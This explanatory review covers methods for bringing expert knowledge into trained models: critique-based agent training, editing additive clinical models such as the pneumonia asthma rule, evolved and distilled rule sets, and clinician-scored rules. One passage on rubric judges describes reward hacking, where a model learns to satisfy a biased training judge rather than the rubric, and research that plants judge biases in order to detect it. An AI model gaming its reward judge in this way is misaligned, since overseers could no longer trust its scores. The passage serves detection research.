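A critique is an explanation of what was wrong with a particular action, unlike a rubric, which describes what a good result contains. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether critiques help to train agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. The agents served airline and retail customers in one set of simulated tasks and shopped online in the other.

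Each agent first attempted the training tasks. A critic then reviewed every step and wrote a critique and a corrected action for each wrong one. For example, an agent might have changed a booking without making a check that the airline's policy required. The researchers left the mistake in the record and trained the agent to produce the critique and then the correction. After training, the agent worked without a critic.

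Across four agents and both sets of tasks, this method raised success rates by an average of 8.4 percentage points over training on corrected actions alone. Critiques alone also beat corrections alone in all eight comparisons, by five points on average. One agent's gain of almost 18 points in the shopping tasks accounts for much of that average, and the other seven gains were between 1.5 and 5.6 points.

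The critic was itself a language model, Gemma 4 31B. Zeng and colleagues varied two kinds of help it received in the customer-service tasks to find out what made its critiques useful. The first was detailed instructions on the types of mistake to look for. The second was task knowledge, which included the correct actions, the customer's hidden situation and the criteria for success. The table gives the success rates of three agents trained on the resulting critiques.

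| Help given to the critic | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and task knowledge | 46.6% | 52.1% | 60.3% |
| Task knowledge only | 40.1% | 50.0% | 60.7% |
| Instructions only | 34.2% | 44.7% | 57.7% |
| Neither | 32.9% | 43.3% | 57.2% |

Removing the task knowledge from the fully informed critic lowered the agents' scores by 7.5 points on average, while removing the detailed instructions lowered them by 2.7. A specialist's knowledge may therefore improve a critique more than detailed reviewing instructions do. But the critic's task knowledge included an answer key, which a clinician reviewing a treatment decision seldom has, and the experiment didn't compare the critic with a human expert.

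### Checking the translation

A translation can look correct and still fail in training. In one of Zhu's pilot tests, the language model used a weight to connect the car's rate of turning to its steering. The weight was meant to be negative, so that the car would steer against any wobble. But in the demonstrations, drivers on a bend steered in the direction the car was already turning, so training made the weight positive and the car wobbled more. A hard constraint on the weight's sign would have prevented this.

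Zhu's system shows users a plain-English summary of the policy, which lets people who can't read code check whether the policy reflects their advice. One participant learned from the summary that the policy used a quantity called "border" to recognise sharp corners, and then used the word in a more precise instruction. But the language model writes the summary while it designs the policy's structure, before training fits the weights. The summary would therefore have described how the wobbling car was meant to steer.

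Comparing independent translations can reveal assumptions that a summary leaves out. In the 2025 racing experiment, the researcher left the constant term out of the steering formula because a car should go straight by default. GPT-4o, given the same advice, included a constant term, which allowed the policy to learn a constant pull to one side. The expert also has to see how the finished policy behaves, because some errors appear only in training. Luo and colleagues checked for expected relationships in the cooling plants, and the same kind of check would work here. For example, a clinician could change only the blood pressure entered into a vasopressor policy and see whether the recommendation moves in the right direction.

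With a rubric, the expert's words stay as written, but the judge has to interpret them every time it marks an answer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) monitors this interpretation by having a stronger judge from a different model family mark the same answers at regular intervals. A growing gap between the two judges' scores suggests that the model is learning to satisfy the training judge rather than the rubric. To study such failures, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately gave judges known biases so that they could identify when a model began to exploit those biases.

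A second judge can't reveal a mistake that both judges share, or something important that the rubric omits. Criteria that physicians write separately and keep out of training can expose some of those omissions, as they did for the feverish baby.

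## Reading and correcting a trained model

Experts can also correct a model after training if they can read what it learned. The standard example comes from a large pneumonia study in the mid-1990s. Researchers trained several kinds of model to predict whether a patient would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes models trained to predict the risk of dying from pneumonia. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate program that learned readable rules produced a rule stating that a history of asthma lowers this risk.

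Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients, although physicians consider asthma a serious risk factor. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the project's physicians thought this pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma tend to notice breathing trouble early and reach care sooner. Hospitals then treated them as urgent cases and often sent them straight to intensive care, which worked well enough to outweigh the added risk from asthma.

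Suppose that 5% of patients with asthma die when they get this care, that 20% would die if sent home, and that 10% of other patients die. A model trained on the records correctly predicts 5% for patients with asthma, because those patients got the care. But the decision to admit them depends on the 20%, which the records don't contain. A hospital that used the model to send low-risk patients home would take away the care that made patients with asthma low-risk.

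Test accuracy couldn't reveal the problem, because the test patients had received the same kind of care. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that a model scores better on the test set if it learns the pattern. External validation might not help either, since another hospital would probably treat asthma just as urgently. The model is right as it stands for an insurer who wants to know how many patients will die under usual care.

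The researchers could have repaired the neural network, for example by retraining it without the patients who had asthma, but they rejected it because they couldn't see what else it had learned. It might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women also received more intensive treatment. They chose logistic regression instead, which had learned the same asthma pattern but as a single weight they could change.

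Their caution was justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model to one of the same data sets and found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. They suspect that these effects have the same cause.

### Models made of separate curves

That readable model was a generalized additive model (GAM), which gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

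g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

For a yes-or-no outcome, E[y] is the probability p of that outcome and g(p) is the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). β₀ is a base score shared by all patients, and each f is a curve that turns one input into points of risk. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Caruana and colleagues also added terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs, and a reader can view each of these terms as a heat map.

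An expert can edit one curve without changing the others because the model only adds them together. With a base score of −2.2, for example, the risk is about 10%. In the pneumonia model, being 86 years old adds 0.35, which raises the score to −1.85 and the risk to 13.6%. If asthma adds −0.3, the risk falls to 10.4%. Setting the asthma curve to zero returns the risk to 13.6% and leaves the age curve unchanged. Training also shifts every curve so that its average over the training patients is zero, so deleting a curve doesn't change their average score.

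The additive model was at least as accurate as the less readable ones. Its AUC was 0.858 on 4,352 test patients, compared with 0.846 for random forests (averages of many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression.

Its curves also revealed peculiarities in the records. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape, and inspection showed that the hospitals had entered all normal rates as zero, leaving no recorded rates between 40 and 120. The risk for age jumped at 67 and again at 86. Experts had earlier divided age and other measurements into ranges for the logistic regression, and an additive model restricted to those ranges had an AUC about 0.01 lower.

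Reading every curve is practical only for a small model. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicted hospital readmission, had 3,956 inputs and more than 4,400 terms, so they looked at the largest terms for individual patients instead. Reviewers who work this way could easily miss a harmful curve that affects only a few patients.

### Editing a sepsis model

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for editing these curves in a web browser. The user selects part of a curve and can move it, flatten it, replace it with a straight line or set it to zero. The tool can also fit the closest curve that never falls, or never rises, over the selected part. This works like a monotonic constraint, but the user applies it after training and can limit it to one side of a U-shaped curve.

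A physician on the team used it to edit a model that predicts whether a child will receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model used seven measurements and 83 keywords from the stated reason for the visit. The data covered 26,564 children at a large hospital, and the model's AUC was 0.865 before editing. The physician edited three curves and discussed each change with three researchers on a video call. Breathing rates and blood pressures are given as differences from the normal value for the child's age.

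| Curve | What the model had learned | Edit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Risk peaks at about 96°F | Straight line from 95 to 96.5°F | 96°F is no more dangerous than 95°F |
| Temperature | Risk dips at 103–104°F | Flattened | Physicians may have delayed treatment to see whether fever medicine worked |
| Temperature | Small dips at 104–105.5°F | Risk never falls | No physiological explanation |
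| Breathing rate | Risk falls when the rate is more than 21 below normal | Flattened | No physiological explanation |
| Breathing rate | Risk fluctuates from 7 to 40 above normal | Risk never falls | Faster breathing should only add to the risk |
| Systolic (peak) blood pressure | Risk falls when pressure is more than 15 mmHg below normal | Flattened | A false alarm is safer than a missed case |
| Systolic blood pressure | Risk fluctuates from about 60 to 80 mmHg above normal | Straight line | No physiological explanation |

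On the breathing-rate curve, the "never falls" edit kept a level stretch between 8 and 28 that a straight line from 7 to 40 would have removed. The level stretch was probably useful, because children with bronchiolitis or asthma often breathe at these rates and seldom need sepsis treatment.

Some of the edits reflect values as much as physiology. Only 19 of the 5,000 children loaded into the tool had a systolic pressure more than 20 mmHg below normal, and most of those readings were probably errors. The physician still preferred to treat these children as high risk. The physician likewise left a sudden rise in risk at very high pressures unedited, although those readings were probably errors too. Wang and colleagues note that they might edit in the opposite direction for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

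They don't report the sepsis model's AUC after editing. They report a change in accuracy only for the pneumonia model, which they edited with a physician in the same way. That model predicted a much lower risk for people over 100 than for people slightly younger. The team raised the older group's risk to match, which affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the tool. The edited model now predicted death for two patients who had survived, so overall accuracy fell by 2/5,000, or 0.0004.

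A drop that small suggests only that the edit did no accidental damage. It doesn't show that the edit is right, because a change affecting 28 patients can hardly alter the overall accuracy even if it is badly wrong. A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that an edit is bad, either. Removing the asthma effect should make the model less accurate on the old records, because the pattern holds in them.

### What the tool checks

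GAM Changer recalculates accuracy, AUC and the number of each type of error after every edit. The user can view these for all patients, for those in the edited part of the curve or for a subgroup such as female patients. The tool also shows how the affected patients differ from the rest. Most of the patients affected by the edit for over-100s, for example, were women.

Each edit goes into a history with the time and a note where the user can explain it. The user can undo edits, compare versions and return to any earlier one, and must confirm every edit before saving the model. A hospital could use this record to find out who changed a curve and why.

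These safeguards are better at catching slips than wrong beliefs. In both medical examples, the tool measured performance on patients from the training data, which doesn't establish how the edited model would perform on new patients. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a user could still introduce bias or deliberately manipulate predictions. They planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor it there.

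### Evolved rule sets

A policy that chooses among many actions is often easier to read as a list of rules than as a set of curves. *EVOTER* (Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen, 2022) uses evolutionary search to produce such lists. Each rule has one or more conditions joined by AND, followed by an action or a prediction. A condition compares an input with a constant or another input. It can also multiply an input by a number, raise it to a power or use its value from a few minutes earlier.

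A default rule at the end applies when no other rule does. The search often settles on the most common answer as the default and then finds rules for the exceptions. The program creates new rule sets by combining blocks of rules from two parents, mixing the parents' rules one by one, or merging the conditions of two rules that recommend the same action. Mutations change single elements, and the program rejects any that create a contradiction, such as an age both over 65 and under 50. It also counts how often each rule applies so it can leave unused rules out of later generations.

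The health results were:

| Task | Evolved rules | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tell malignant from benign breast tumours | 98% correct, 5 conditions | Decision tree: 98% correct, 127 decision points |
| Predict dangerously low blood pressure in the next 30 minutes | Detected 96% of cases, with false alarms for 39% of other cases | None given |
| Choose between two "interventions" in heart failure | 10.8% predicted deaths | Neural network policies: 10.7% |
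| Choose drugs for hospital patients with diabetes | 99% predicted to go home and not return | Records: 78% went home, 60% were not readmitted |

Only the first two rows compare predictions with what happened. In the second row, if one patient in ten were about to develop low pressure, 1,000 patients would produce 96 correct alarms and about 355 false ones. The "interventions" in the third row were changes in ejection fraction and serum creatinine, which are measurements of the heart and kidneys, so the task tested the search method, not a treatment. The diabetes figure comes from a predictor that was right about 80% of the time, so a jump to 99% is more likely to come from errors in that predictor than from better prescribing.

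Rules are also harder to edit than curves. In the blood-pressure task, only the first matching rule takes effect. One published rule predicts normal pressure if the current average is below 97.53 mmHg. If an expert deleted it, a patient with a steady pressure of 80 would instead match a later rule that predicts high pressure whenever the readings vary little. The expert would have to check the whole list after every deletion.

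Even a short rule can mislead its reader. One diabetes rule prescribes the drug pioglitazone if

(admitted by court or police) ≥ 1.045 × (circulatory diagnosis),

where each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no. For a patient with a circulatory diagnosis, the right side is 1.045 and the left side is at most 1, so the rule never applies. Without that diagnosis, the right side is 0 and the rule always applies. The domain expert who translated the rules into plain English wrote the reverse, that patients with a circulatory diagnosis should get pioglitazone. This matters because pioglitazone can cause or worsen heart failure. The expert's version of the next rule has the same kind of reversal, yet the expert judged the rule set to be a meaningful treatment policy.

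Shahrzad and colleagues suggest adding a way for experts to edit the rules, to remove redundant or biased ones and add safety limits. They don't test this extension. A test would need to check whether experts understand the rules correctly before they change them.

### Rules distilled from a neural network

If a hospital already has an accurate neural network, a builder can evolve rules to copy it. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) scores each rule set by how often it gives the same answer as the network. In the main version, the search also favours rule sets with fewer conditions and looks for the best trade-offs between agreement and simplicity.

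The researchers tested the method on data about breast tumours, heart disease and diabetes. They trained the network only on cases near the middle of each data set, then tested it on held-out cases of the same kind and on cases with extreme values. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the middle group was 80% of the data. Both kinds of rule set come from searches that favoured short sets.

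| Data | Test cases | Network | Rules evolved from the records | Rules distilled from the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | Middle | 100.0 | 95.3 | 94.7 |
| Breast tumours | Extreme | 75.9 | 92.2 | 92.5 |
| Heart disease | Middle | 88.8 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| Heart disease | Extreme | 77.7 | 84.9 | 84.8 |
| Diabetes | Middle | 74.9 | 72.7 | 72.4 |
| Diabetes | Extreme | 69.2 | 70.9 | 69.8 |

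Favouring brevity cut the average number of conditions in the distilled rule sets from 39 to 1.5 for breast tumours, from 132 to 7 for heart disease and from 103 to 5.8 for diabetes. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Kodavanti and colleagues think short rules are less likely to fit noise.

The researchers repeated the experiment with middle groups of 90% and 95%. Across all nine combinations, the short distilled rules beat the network seven times on extreme cases but only once on middle cases. Distilled rules beat rules evolved directly from the records in 15 of 18 comparisons when the search ignored length, but in only 8 of 18 when both searches favoured short rules. A builder who has the records may therefore gain little by copying a network.

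Copying the network is more useful when the records are unavailable. Kodavanti and colleagues also generated random inputs and used the network's outputs as training data. In a version that ignored length, this lowered the rules' accuracy on middle cases of heart disease from 90.0% to 83.5%.

The distilled rules were right on 92.5% of extreme breast tumour cases and the network on 75.9%, so the rules are also an imperfect copy of the network. The two must have disagreed on at least about one in six of these cases, though Kodavanti and colleagues don't report how often they agreed. An expert who approved the rules would have learned little about how the network treats those patients. The approval is worth much more if the hospital then replaces the network with the rules.

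### Testing rules on a policy that acts over time

An error in a sequential policy may show up only many steps later, so reading the policy's rules isn't enough to tell whether a change would help. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) describes LEGIBLE, a method that tests changes by running them.

LEGIBLE first records the decisions of a trained policy over 600 episodes and learns rules for when the policy takes an action and rules for when it avoids one. The method favours inputs that mattered to the policy's decisions, and it keeps only rules that are at least 90% accurate and apply in at least 1% of situations. In the maze game PAC-Man, one rule was to avoid going north when there is a wall to the north.

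An expert then states relations between situations. In PAC-Man, rotating the whole situation by 90 degrees should rotate the correct action by 90 degrees. The program uses the rule about north to derive matching rules for the other three directions. A clinician could state a similar relation for vasopressors: if the policy starts the drug at a blood pressure of 60 mmHg, it should also start it at 55, all else being equal.

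Finally, the program tests each group of derived rules by applying it while the policy runs. If exactly one recommended action applies, the policy must take it. Otherwise, the program blocks any actions the rules forbid and lets the policy choose from the rest. A group passes if it significantly raises the average reward. The program then combines groups as long as the reward keeps rising.

Tappler and colleagues tested LEGIBLE in six PAC-Man levels and five driving simulations. The table gives average rewards.

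| Environment | Original policy | With rules | Trained twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Man, small | 1,024 | 1,269 | 1,018 |
| PAC-Man, small, no capsules | 451 | 636 | 448 |
| PAC-Man, medium | 1,340 | 1,601 | 1,371 |
| PAC-Man, medium, no capsules | 841 | 1,050 | 789 |
| PAC-Man, original size | 1,591 | 2,014 | 1,552 |
| PAC-Man, original size, no capsules | 785 | 1,195 | 796 |
| Highway | 41.7 | 110.4 | 68.9 |
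| Highway, fast version | 48.1 | 193.8 | 74.3 |
| Merging | 23.8 | 28.7 | 25.6 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| Roundabout | 361 | 777 | 499 |

The rules raised the reward in every task, and they raised it more than doubling the amount of training did. It is less clear how much the expert's relations contributed. Between 5% and 16% of the groups of rules derived from those relations improved a policy, but groups of random rules did so more often in the two highway tasks and the merging task. Tappler and colleagues didn't measure how far the best random groups could raise the reward when combined.

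LEGIBLE also protects against an expert's mistake, because a relation that produces harmful rules should fail the test. But each test takes 100 to 250 episodes, and the program tested about 100 groups for a typical PAC-Man policy, which took some 25,000 games. A hospital could run that many episodes only in a simulator.

### Where an edited effect can hide

Setting a curve to zero may leave much of its effect in the model. The pneumonia records also contained wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are both common in people with asthma. If the curves for those conditions had absorbed part of the asthma effect, patients with asthma would still get low predictions after the edit. Changing only the asthma entry for a test patient wouldn't reveal this, so the expert should also compare the average prediction for real patients with asthma before and after the edit.

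Removing asthma from the data before training would make the problem worse, because the model would attribute more of its effect to other inputs and nobody would see a suspicious curve. In *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) therefore advises builders to keep such inputs during training and edit their learned effects afterwards.

Correlated inputs can also make a sensible edit harmful. In a simulation in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models* (2025), a model learned opposite curves for two nearly identical inputs, and the curves almost cancelled out. Suppose a model contains two blood-pressure readings taken a minute apart, and at low pressure one adds 0.8 to the risk and the other subtracts 0.8. An expert who sees only the second curve would delete it as absurd. The model would then add 0.8 for low pressure instead of almost nothing.

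Errors can also remain in the terms for pairs of inputs. Caruana shows that an effect can be moved from a single input's curve into a pair term without changing any prediction, so an expert who corrects the curve may miss the rest of the effect. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) addresses this problem in a model of sideways ground movement in earthquakes. The researchers first corrected the curves for three inputs, including groundwater depth and the strength of the shaking. They then used the corrected curves to rebuild the pair terms, replacing only the regions that differed strongly from what experts would expect.

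### When the expert is mistaken

An edit can also build a false belief into the model. Physicians had no strong evidence that people over 100 are at higher risk from pneumonia than the model predicted. Caruana and colleagues thought the low predicted risk probably came from having so few patients that old, but mention that people who live so long may be unusually resilient. Training on another sample would show whether the low prediction was noise, but not whether it reflected resilience or better care.

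The seven data scientists who tried GAM Changer on a loan model disagreed about one of the model's curves. It gave applicants with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying, and five of the seven thought this made sense because such people may have little experience with loans. But two of those five removed the pattern. One argued that other inputs already covered inexperience, and the other didn't want to punish people for having no debt. A third kept it, and a fourth wanted to ask a finance expert first. One participant warned that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

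An expert who correctly objects to a learned effect may not know what value should replace it. Wang and colleagues set the asthma effect to zero, which gives patients with asthma an average risk, although their physicians believed that the true risk without treatment might be higher. Nobody can tell from the records how much higher, because they don't show what happens to such patients at home.

An edited curve should at least show which parts no longer come from the data. In *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), researchers corrected two curves in a model that finds storm clouds in satellite images. They removed the error bars from the parts they had changed because the original uncertainty estimates no longer applied there.

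## What happens when clinicians score a model's rules

*Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method in which a group of clinicians judge a model's individual rules without seeing how those rules relate to outcomes in the data. A final round of training then relies less on the rules where the clinicians disagree with the data. The paper demonstrated the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. When a physician edits a curve, by contrast, the result depends on one person's judgement, and that person has already seen what the model learned.

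Judging rules may be easier than writing them. In *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, Trojan, Laurenzi and colleagues (2024) asked an expert to write down when a cancer patient would need an unplanned visit, for example after fever with fatigue, joint pain and cough. When applied to the app diaries of 214 patients, these conditions predicted none of their 54 unplanned visits. Rules learned from the diaries had a recall of 19%, but only 5% of their alerts were right. Two cancer specialists could follow the learned rules and suggest changes, but Trojan and colleagues didn't measure whether the changes helped.

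### From decision trees to two rankings

The method starts with gradient-boosted trees. Each path through a tree is a list of conditions, so a program can turn it into a rule. One rule might cover patients who are over 75, have a systolic blood pressure below 80 and score below 10 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates responsiveness from 3 (deep coma) to 15 (fully alert). For each patient, rule k has a value rₖ of 1 if all its conditions hold and 0 otherwise. A logistic regression then adds up the weights of the rules that apply:

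log odds of death = c₀ + c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + …

Training penalizes the total size of the weights, which sets most of them to zero. This technique, called LASSO, kept 126 of about 2,000 rules in the intensive care model. The procedure up to this point is called RuleFit.

Clinicians then rate the rules one at a time. For each rule, they see a comparison between the patients who meet it and all patients, and choose one of five answers, from much lower risk to much higher risk. Gennatas and colleagues paid 15 clinicians $100 each to rate all 126 rules, which took 41 minutes on average. Reviewing the data directly would have meant reading 24,508 cases with 17 measurements each.

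Finally, the program ranks the rules twice, by the outcome rate in the data and by the clinicians' average answer. The disagreement on a rule is

disagreement = (model rank − expert rank) / spread,

where the spread is the standard deviation of the clinicians' answers. Dividing by it gives more influence to answers on which the clinicians agree among themselves.

*Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness in the pediatric intensive care* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) used this measure in a model that predicts when a child can come off a ventilator. The model had 46 rules, and rank 1 marked the lowest chance of successful extubation (removal of the breathing tube). One rule had a model rank of 1, an expert rank of 43 and a spread of 0.65, so its disagreement was (1 − 43) / 0.65, or about −65. The table compares it with four other rules.

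| Patients the rule covers | Model rank | Expert rank | Spread | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intubated for 12 hours, lightly sedated | 1 | 43 | 0.65 | −65.1 |
| Low airway pressure, very low coma score | 30 | 4 | 0.69 | 37.7 |
| Not intubated on the day of surgery, slower ventilator rate, higher end pressure | 17 | 32 | 0.41 | −36.7 |
| On at least 48% oxygen a few hours earlier | 22 | 13 | 0.29 | 31.2 |
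| Low ventilator pressures, little or no leg movement | 11 | 33 | 1.06 | −20.8 |

The nine-place gap in the fourth row counts as a larger disagreement than the 22-place gap in the last row because the experts were nearly unanimous about the oxygen rule. But experts can also be unanimous because none of them has a view. They rated the patients in the third row as no different from average, and their ratings varied so little that a modest gap ranked as the third-largest disagreement.

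The scores can enter the final training in two ways. The hard version drops the rules with the largest disagreements. The soft version keeps them all but makes the disputed ones more expensive. In its simplest form, it minimises

misfit to the data + λ × Σ |disagreementₖ| × |cₖ|.

This penalty is about three times as large per unit of weight for the rule in the first row as for the one in the last. If λ is very large, only rules with no disagreement remain in the model.

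Both versions can only weaken a rule, so reversing its effect still takes a direct edit. If clinicians had scored a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, the rule would have lost influence, but the model wouldn't have learned that asthma is dangerous.

### Two faults in the intensive care records

The largest disagreements led Gennatas and colleagues to two faults in their data, which came from a widely used public database of patients at one Boston hospital. One involved coma scores. Clinicians expected patients with very low scores to die more often than they did in the records. Staff can't assess the responsiveness of an intubated patient, and the database had given all such patients the lowest possible score, so a low score could mean either a deep coma or intubation. Among patients with a score below 8, 28% of those without a breathing tube died, compared with 19%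 of those with one.

The second fault concerned the oxygen ratio, which compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen in the air they breathe. Clinicians expected patients with a high ratio to do well, but their risk in the data was higher. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. Nearly all of these patients were breathing without a tube. A rule for ratios above 336.67 therefore selected only patients with a real measurement, about 60% of whom were intubated. In that group, 13% of the intubated patients died, compared with 4.6% of the others. The clinicians' estimate fitted the 4.6% death rate among patients without a tube, but in the model a high ratio stood in for intubation, which wasn't among the inputs.

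The researchers identified both faults, using the clinicians' answers to decide where to look. They checked with the database's maintainers and rebuilt the intubation records. Other disagreements probably came from mistakes by the clinicians, who overestimated the danger of being over 80 with otherwise good measurements and underestimated the danger of high urea or bilirubin in the blood. The penalty is the same for both kinds of disagreement, so it also weakens rules on which the data were right.

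To test the method, the group trained models on records from 2001 to 2008 and removed rules in batches, starting with the most disputed. This lowered the AUC on held-out patients from the same records. The group also tested the models on the same patients after the maintainers had rebuilt many of the measurements, and on new patients treated up to 2012. In both tests, removing the most disputed rules raised the AUC, but it fell again when only the 53 least disputed rules remained.

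This difference between internal and external results is expected. RuleFit's weights were already the best fit to the original records, so further restrictions could hardly improve the fit to similar patients. But restrictions can help when a pattern changes. For example, if a hospital coded intubated patients differently, a low coma score would no longer suggest that a patient had a breathing tube.

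The models with less disputed rules also needed fewer training patients to reach their best performance on the rebuilt records, about 400 compared with about 800 for the full set. Using fewer rules might reduce the data needed whatever the rules contain, but it can't fully explain the difference, because the advantage disappeared when the group both trained and tested on the rebuilt records.

### A second children's unit

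Digitale and colleagues trained their model in one children's intensive care unit and tested it externally in another unit in the same academic health system. The records covered 1,436 intubations, divided into 56,378 four-hour windows. For each window, the model predicted whether the child would be successfully extubated 12 hours later, without needing a new tube within 48 hours. Twenty-five doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists rated the model's rules.

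| Model | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 46 rules | 0.817 | 0.791 |
| Soft penalty | 0.812 | 0.796 |
| 1 rule dropped | 0.814 | 0.797 |
| 3 rules dropped | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| 5 rules dropped | 0.813 | 0.797 |
| 7 rules dropped | 0.810 | 0.797 |
| 10 rules dropped | 0.808 | 0.795 |
| 11 rules dropped | 0.808 | 0.796 |

The best version's AUC rose by 0.007 in the second unit (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.013). It would correctly order about seven more of every 1,000 random pairs of one successful window and one other. Digitale and colleagues consider differences of this size unlikely to be clinically meaningful.

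They also report that the drop in AUC from the internal to the external test shrank from 0.026 to 0.016, which they take as evidence of better generalisation. But the gap can also narrow because the model does worse on the internal test. With seven rules dropped, the gap narrowed by 0.013, and more than half of that came from the lower internal AUC.

Most of the external gain came from dropping the rule with the disagreement of −65, which raised the AUC by 0.006 on its own. None of the training windows this rule covered ended in a successful extubation, but the success rate was 0.2 in the internal test data and 0.4 in the second unit. Digitale and colleagues suspect that the experts misread the rule, taking 12 hours as the time when clinicians tried to remove the tube. If so, the experts improved the model by accident. Automatically checking whether each rule's success rate was consistent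 across parts of the training data might have caught the problem without the experts.

The group also used the test results to choose the version with three rules dropped, because it had no separate data for that choice. It therefore reported all seven versions, each of which beat the original in the second unit. However, all seven also had their weights refitted by ridge regression, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero, while the original used LASSO. The comparison didn't include a ridge model with all 46 rules, which would have shown how much the refitting contributed.

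The survey went to clinicians in both units, so the experts may also have known things about the second unit that the training data couldn't contain. Surveying clinicians at a new site is a sensible way to prepare a model for it, but it makes the result less informative about sites where none of the experts work. The outcome also largely recorded when clinicians chose to remove the tube, so the experts' ratings may have helped the model predict their colleagues' habits as well as the children's readiness.

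### Pruning and rewriting an alarm's rules

In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave experts more control over the rules. Their system uses heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen level, recorded every second, to predict whether a patient's blood pressure or blood oxygen will become dangerously low in the next three hours. They trained a random forest on data from patients in an intensive care unit in Guangzhou, China, and then converted it into rules. The system raises an alarm whenever all the conditions of any one rule are met.

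| Stage | Rules | Internal F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All rules from the forest | 3,198 | 0.48 |
| After automatic pruning with LASSO | 389 | 0.52 |
| After expert review and retraining | 180 | 0.56 |

Three experts scored each of the 389 rules for plausibility from 1 to 3. The program dropped a rule if its average score was 1 and its accuracy was in the lowest third. That third contained only about 130 rules, so these two conditions can't account for all 209 that were removed. Wang and colleagues mention one other reason for removing a rule, that it required the same vital sign to rise and fall at once.

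A panel of 15 experts then reviewed the cases that had triggered each remaining rule. They changed or added conditions by majority vote, and a program searched for new thresholds. The improvement from 0.52 to 0.56 is therefore the combined effect of removing rules, the experts' edits and the new thresholds. Automatic pruning had already produced a gain of the same size without any experts. In a system where every extra rule can only add alarms, removing rules is likely to reduce false alarms regardless of who chooses which rules to remove.

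The experts never saw the internal test set, but the group used it to tune the forest, so the internal scores aren't fully independent either. The external test set had 4,177 patients and 2,529 events, and came from the same Boston hospital that Gennatas and colleagues had studied.

| Model | External F1 | Events predicted | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed rules | 0.53 | 1,045 | 20 minutes |
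| Forest, standard cut-off of 0.5 | 0.46 | 851 | 30 minutes |
| Forest, cut-off chosen for the best F1 | 0.48 | 1,109 | 40 minutes |

A third cut-off for the forest, chosen to balance missed events against false alarms, gave an F1 of only 0.20. The best-F1 cut-off provides a more informative comparison. There, the forest predicted slightly more events than the reviewed rules and gave twice as much warning, but the rules scored higher because a larger share of their alarms were correct. The published figures imply a precision of about 74% for the rules, compared with 53% for the forest. Whether the higher precision justifies losing 20 minutes of warning depends on how staff respond to false alarms.

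The finished system had a higher F1 than the forest in the external comparison, but the comparison didn't include the 389 rules from before the review, so it doesn't show whether the experts were responsible. Clinicians had also helped define the events by judging when a fall in blood pressure or oxygen called for treatment, which may have favoured rules that follow clinical reasoning.

### Four rounds on a head-injury model

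*Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes HACHI, a system in which clinicians review a model while it is being built. An AI agent that runs on a language model reads clinical notes and proposes yes-no questions, such as whether the note mentions the patient having a headache. It answers each question for every patient and fits a logistic regression to the answers from a small set of questions. It then tries replacing one question at a time and keeps a replacement if predictions improve. After each round, clinicians and data scientists spend one to two hours reviewing the result and then change the instructions, the data or the selection procedure.

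The first model predicts whether a child who comes to the emergency department with a head injury has a traumatic brain injury. Doctors need to decide which children should have a CT scan, because the radiation carries a risk. The team included an emergency physician, a clinical data analyst and three data scientists. They started with 400 children who had a brain injury and 400 who didn't, from two hospital campuses in Oakland and Mission Bay, and limited the model to five questions.

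| Round | What the five questions asked about, with weights | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of consciousness 2.70, brain bleed 1.74, neurological event 1.58, coma score mentioned 1.23, no seizures 1.10 | 0.92 |
| 2 | Loss of consciousness 3.46, normal coma score at age 2 or over 1.50, convulsions 1.04, altered mental state 0.82, intact cranial nerves −0.65 | 0.90 |
| 3 | Loss of consciousness 4.34, earlier mild brain injury 1.41, bruise at the back of the head 1.21, vision changes 1.07, intact memory −0.53 | 0.90 |
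| 4 | Loss of consciousness 1.58, altered mental state 0.73, headache 0.25, head trauma 0.08, normal gait −0.22 | 0.91 |

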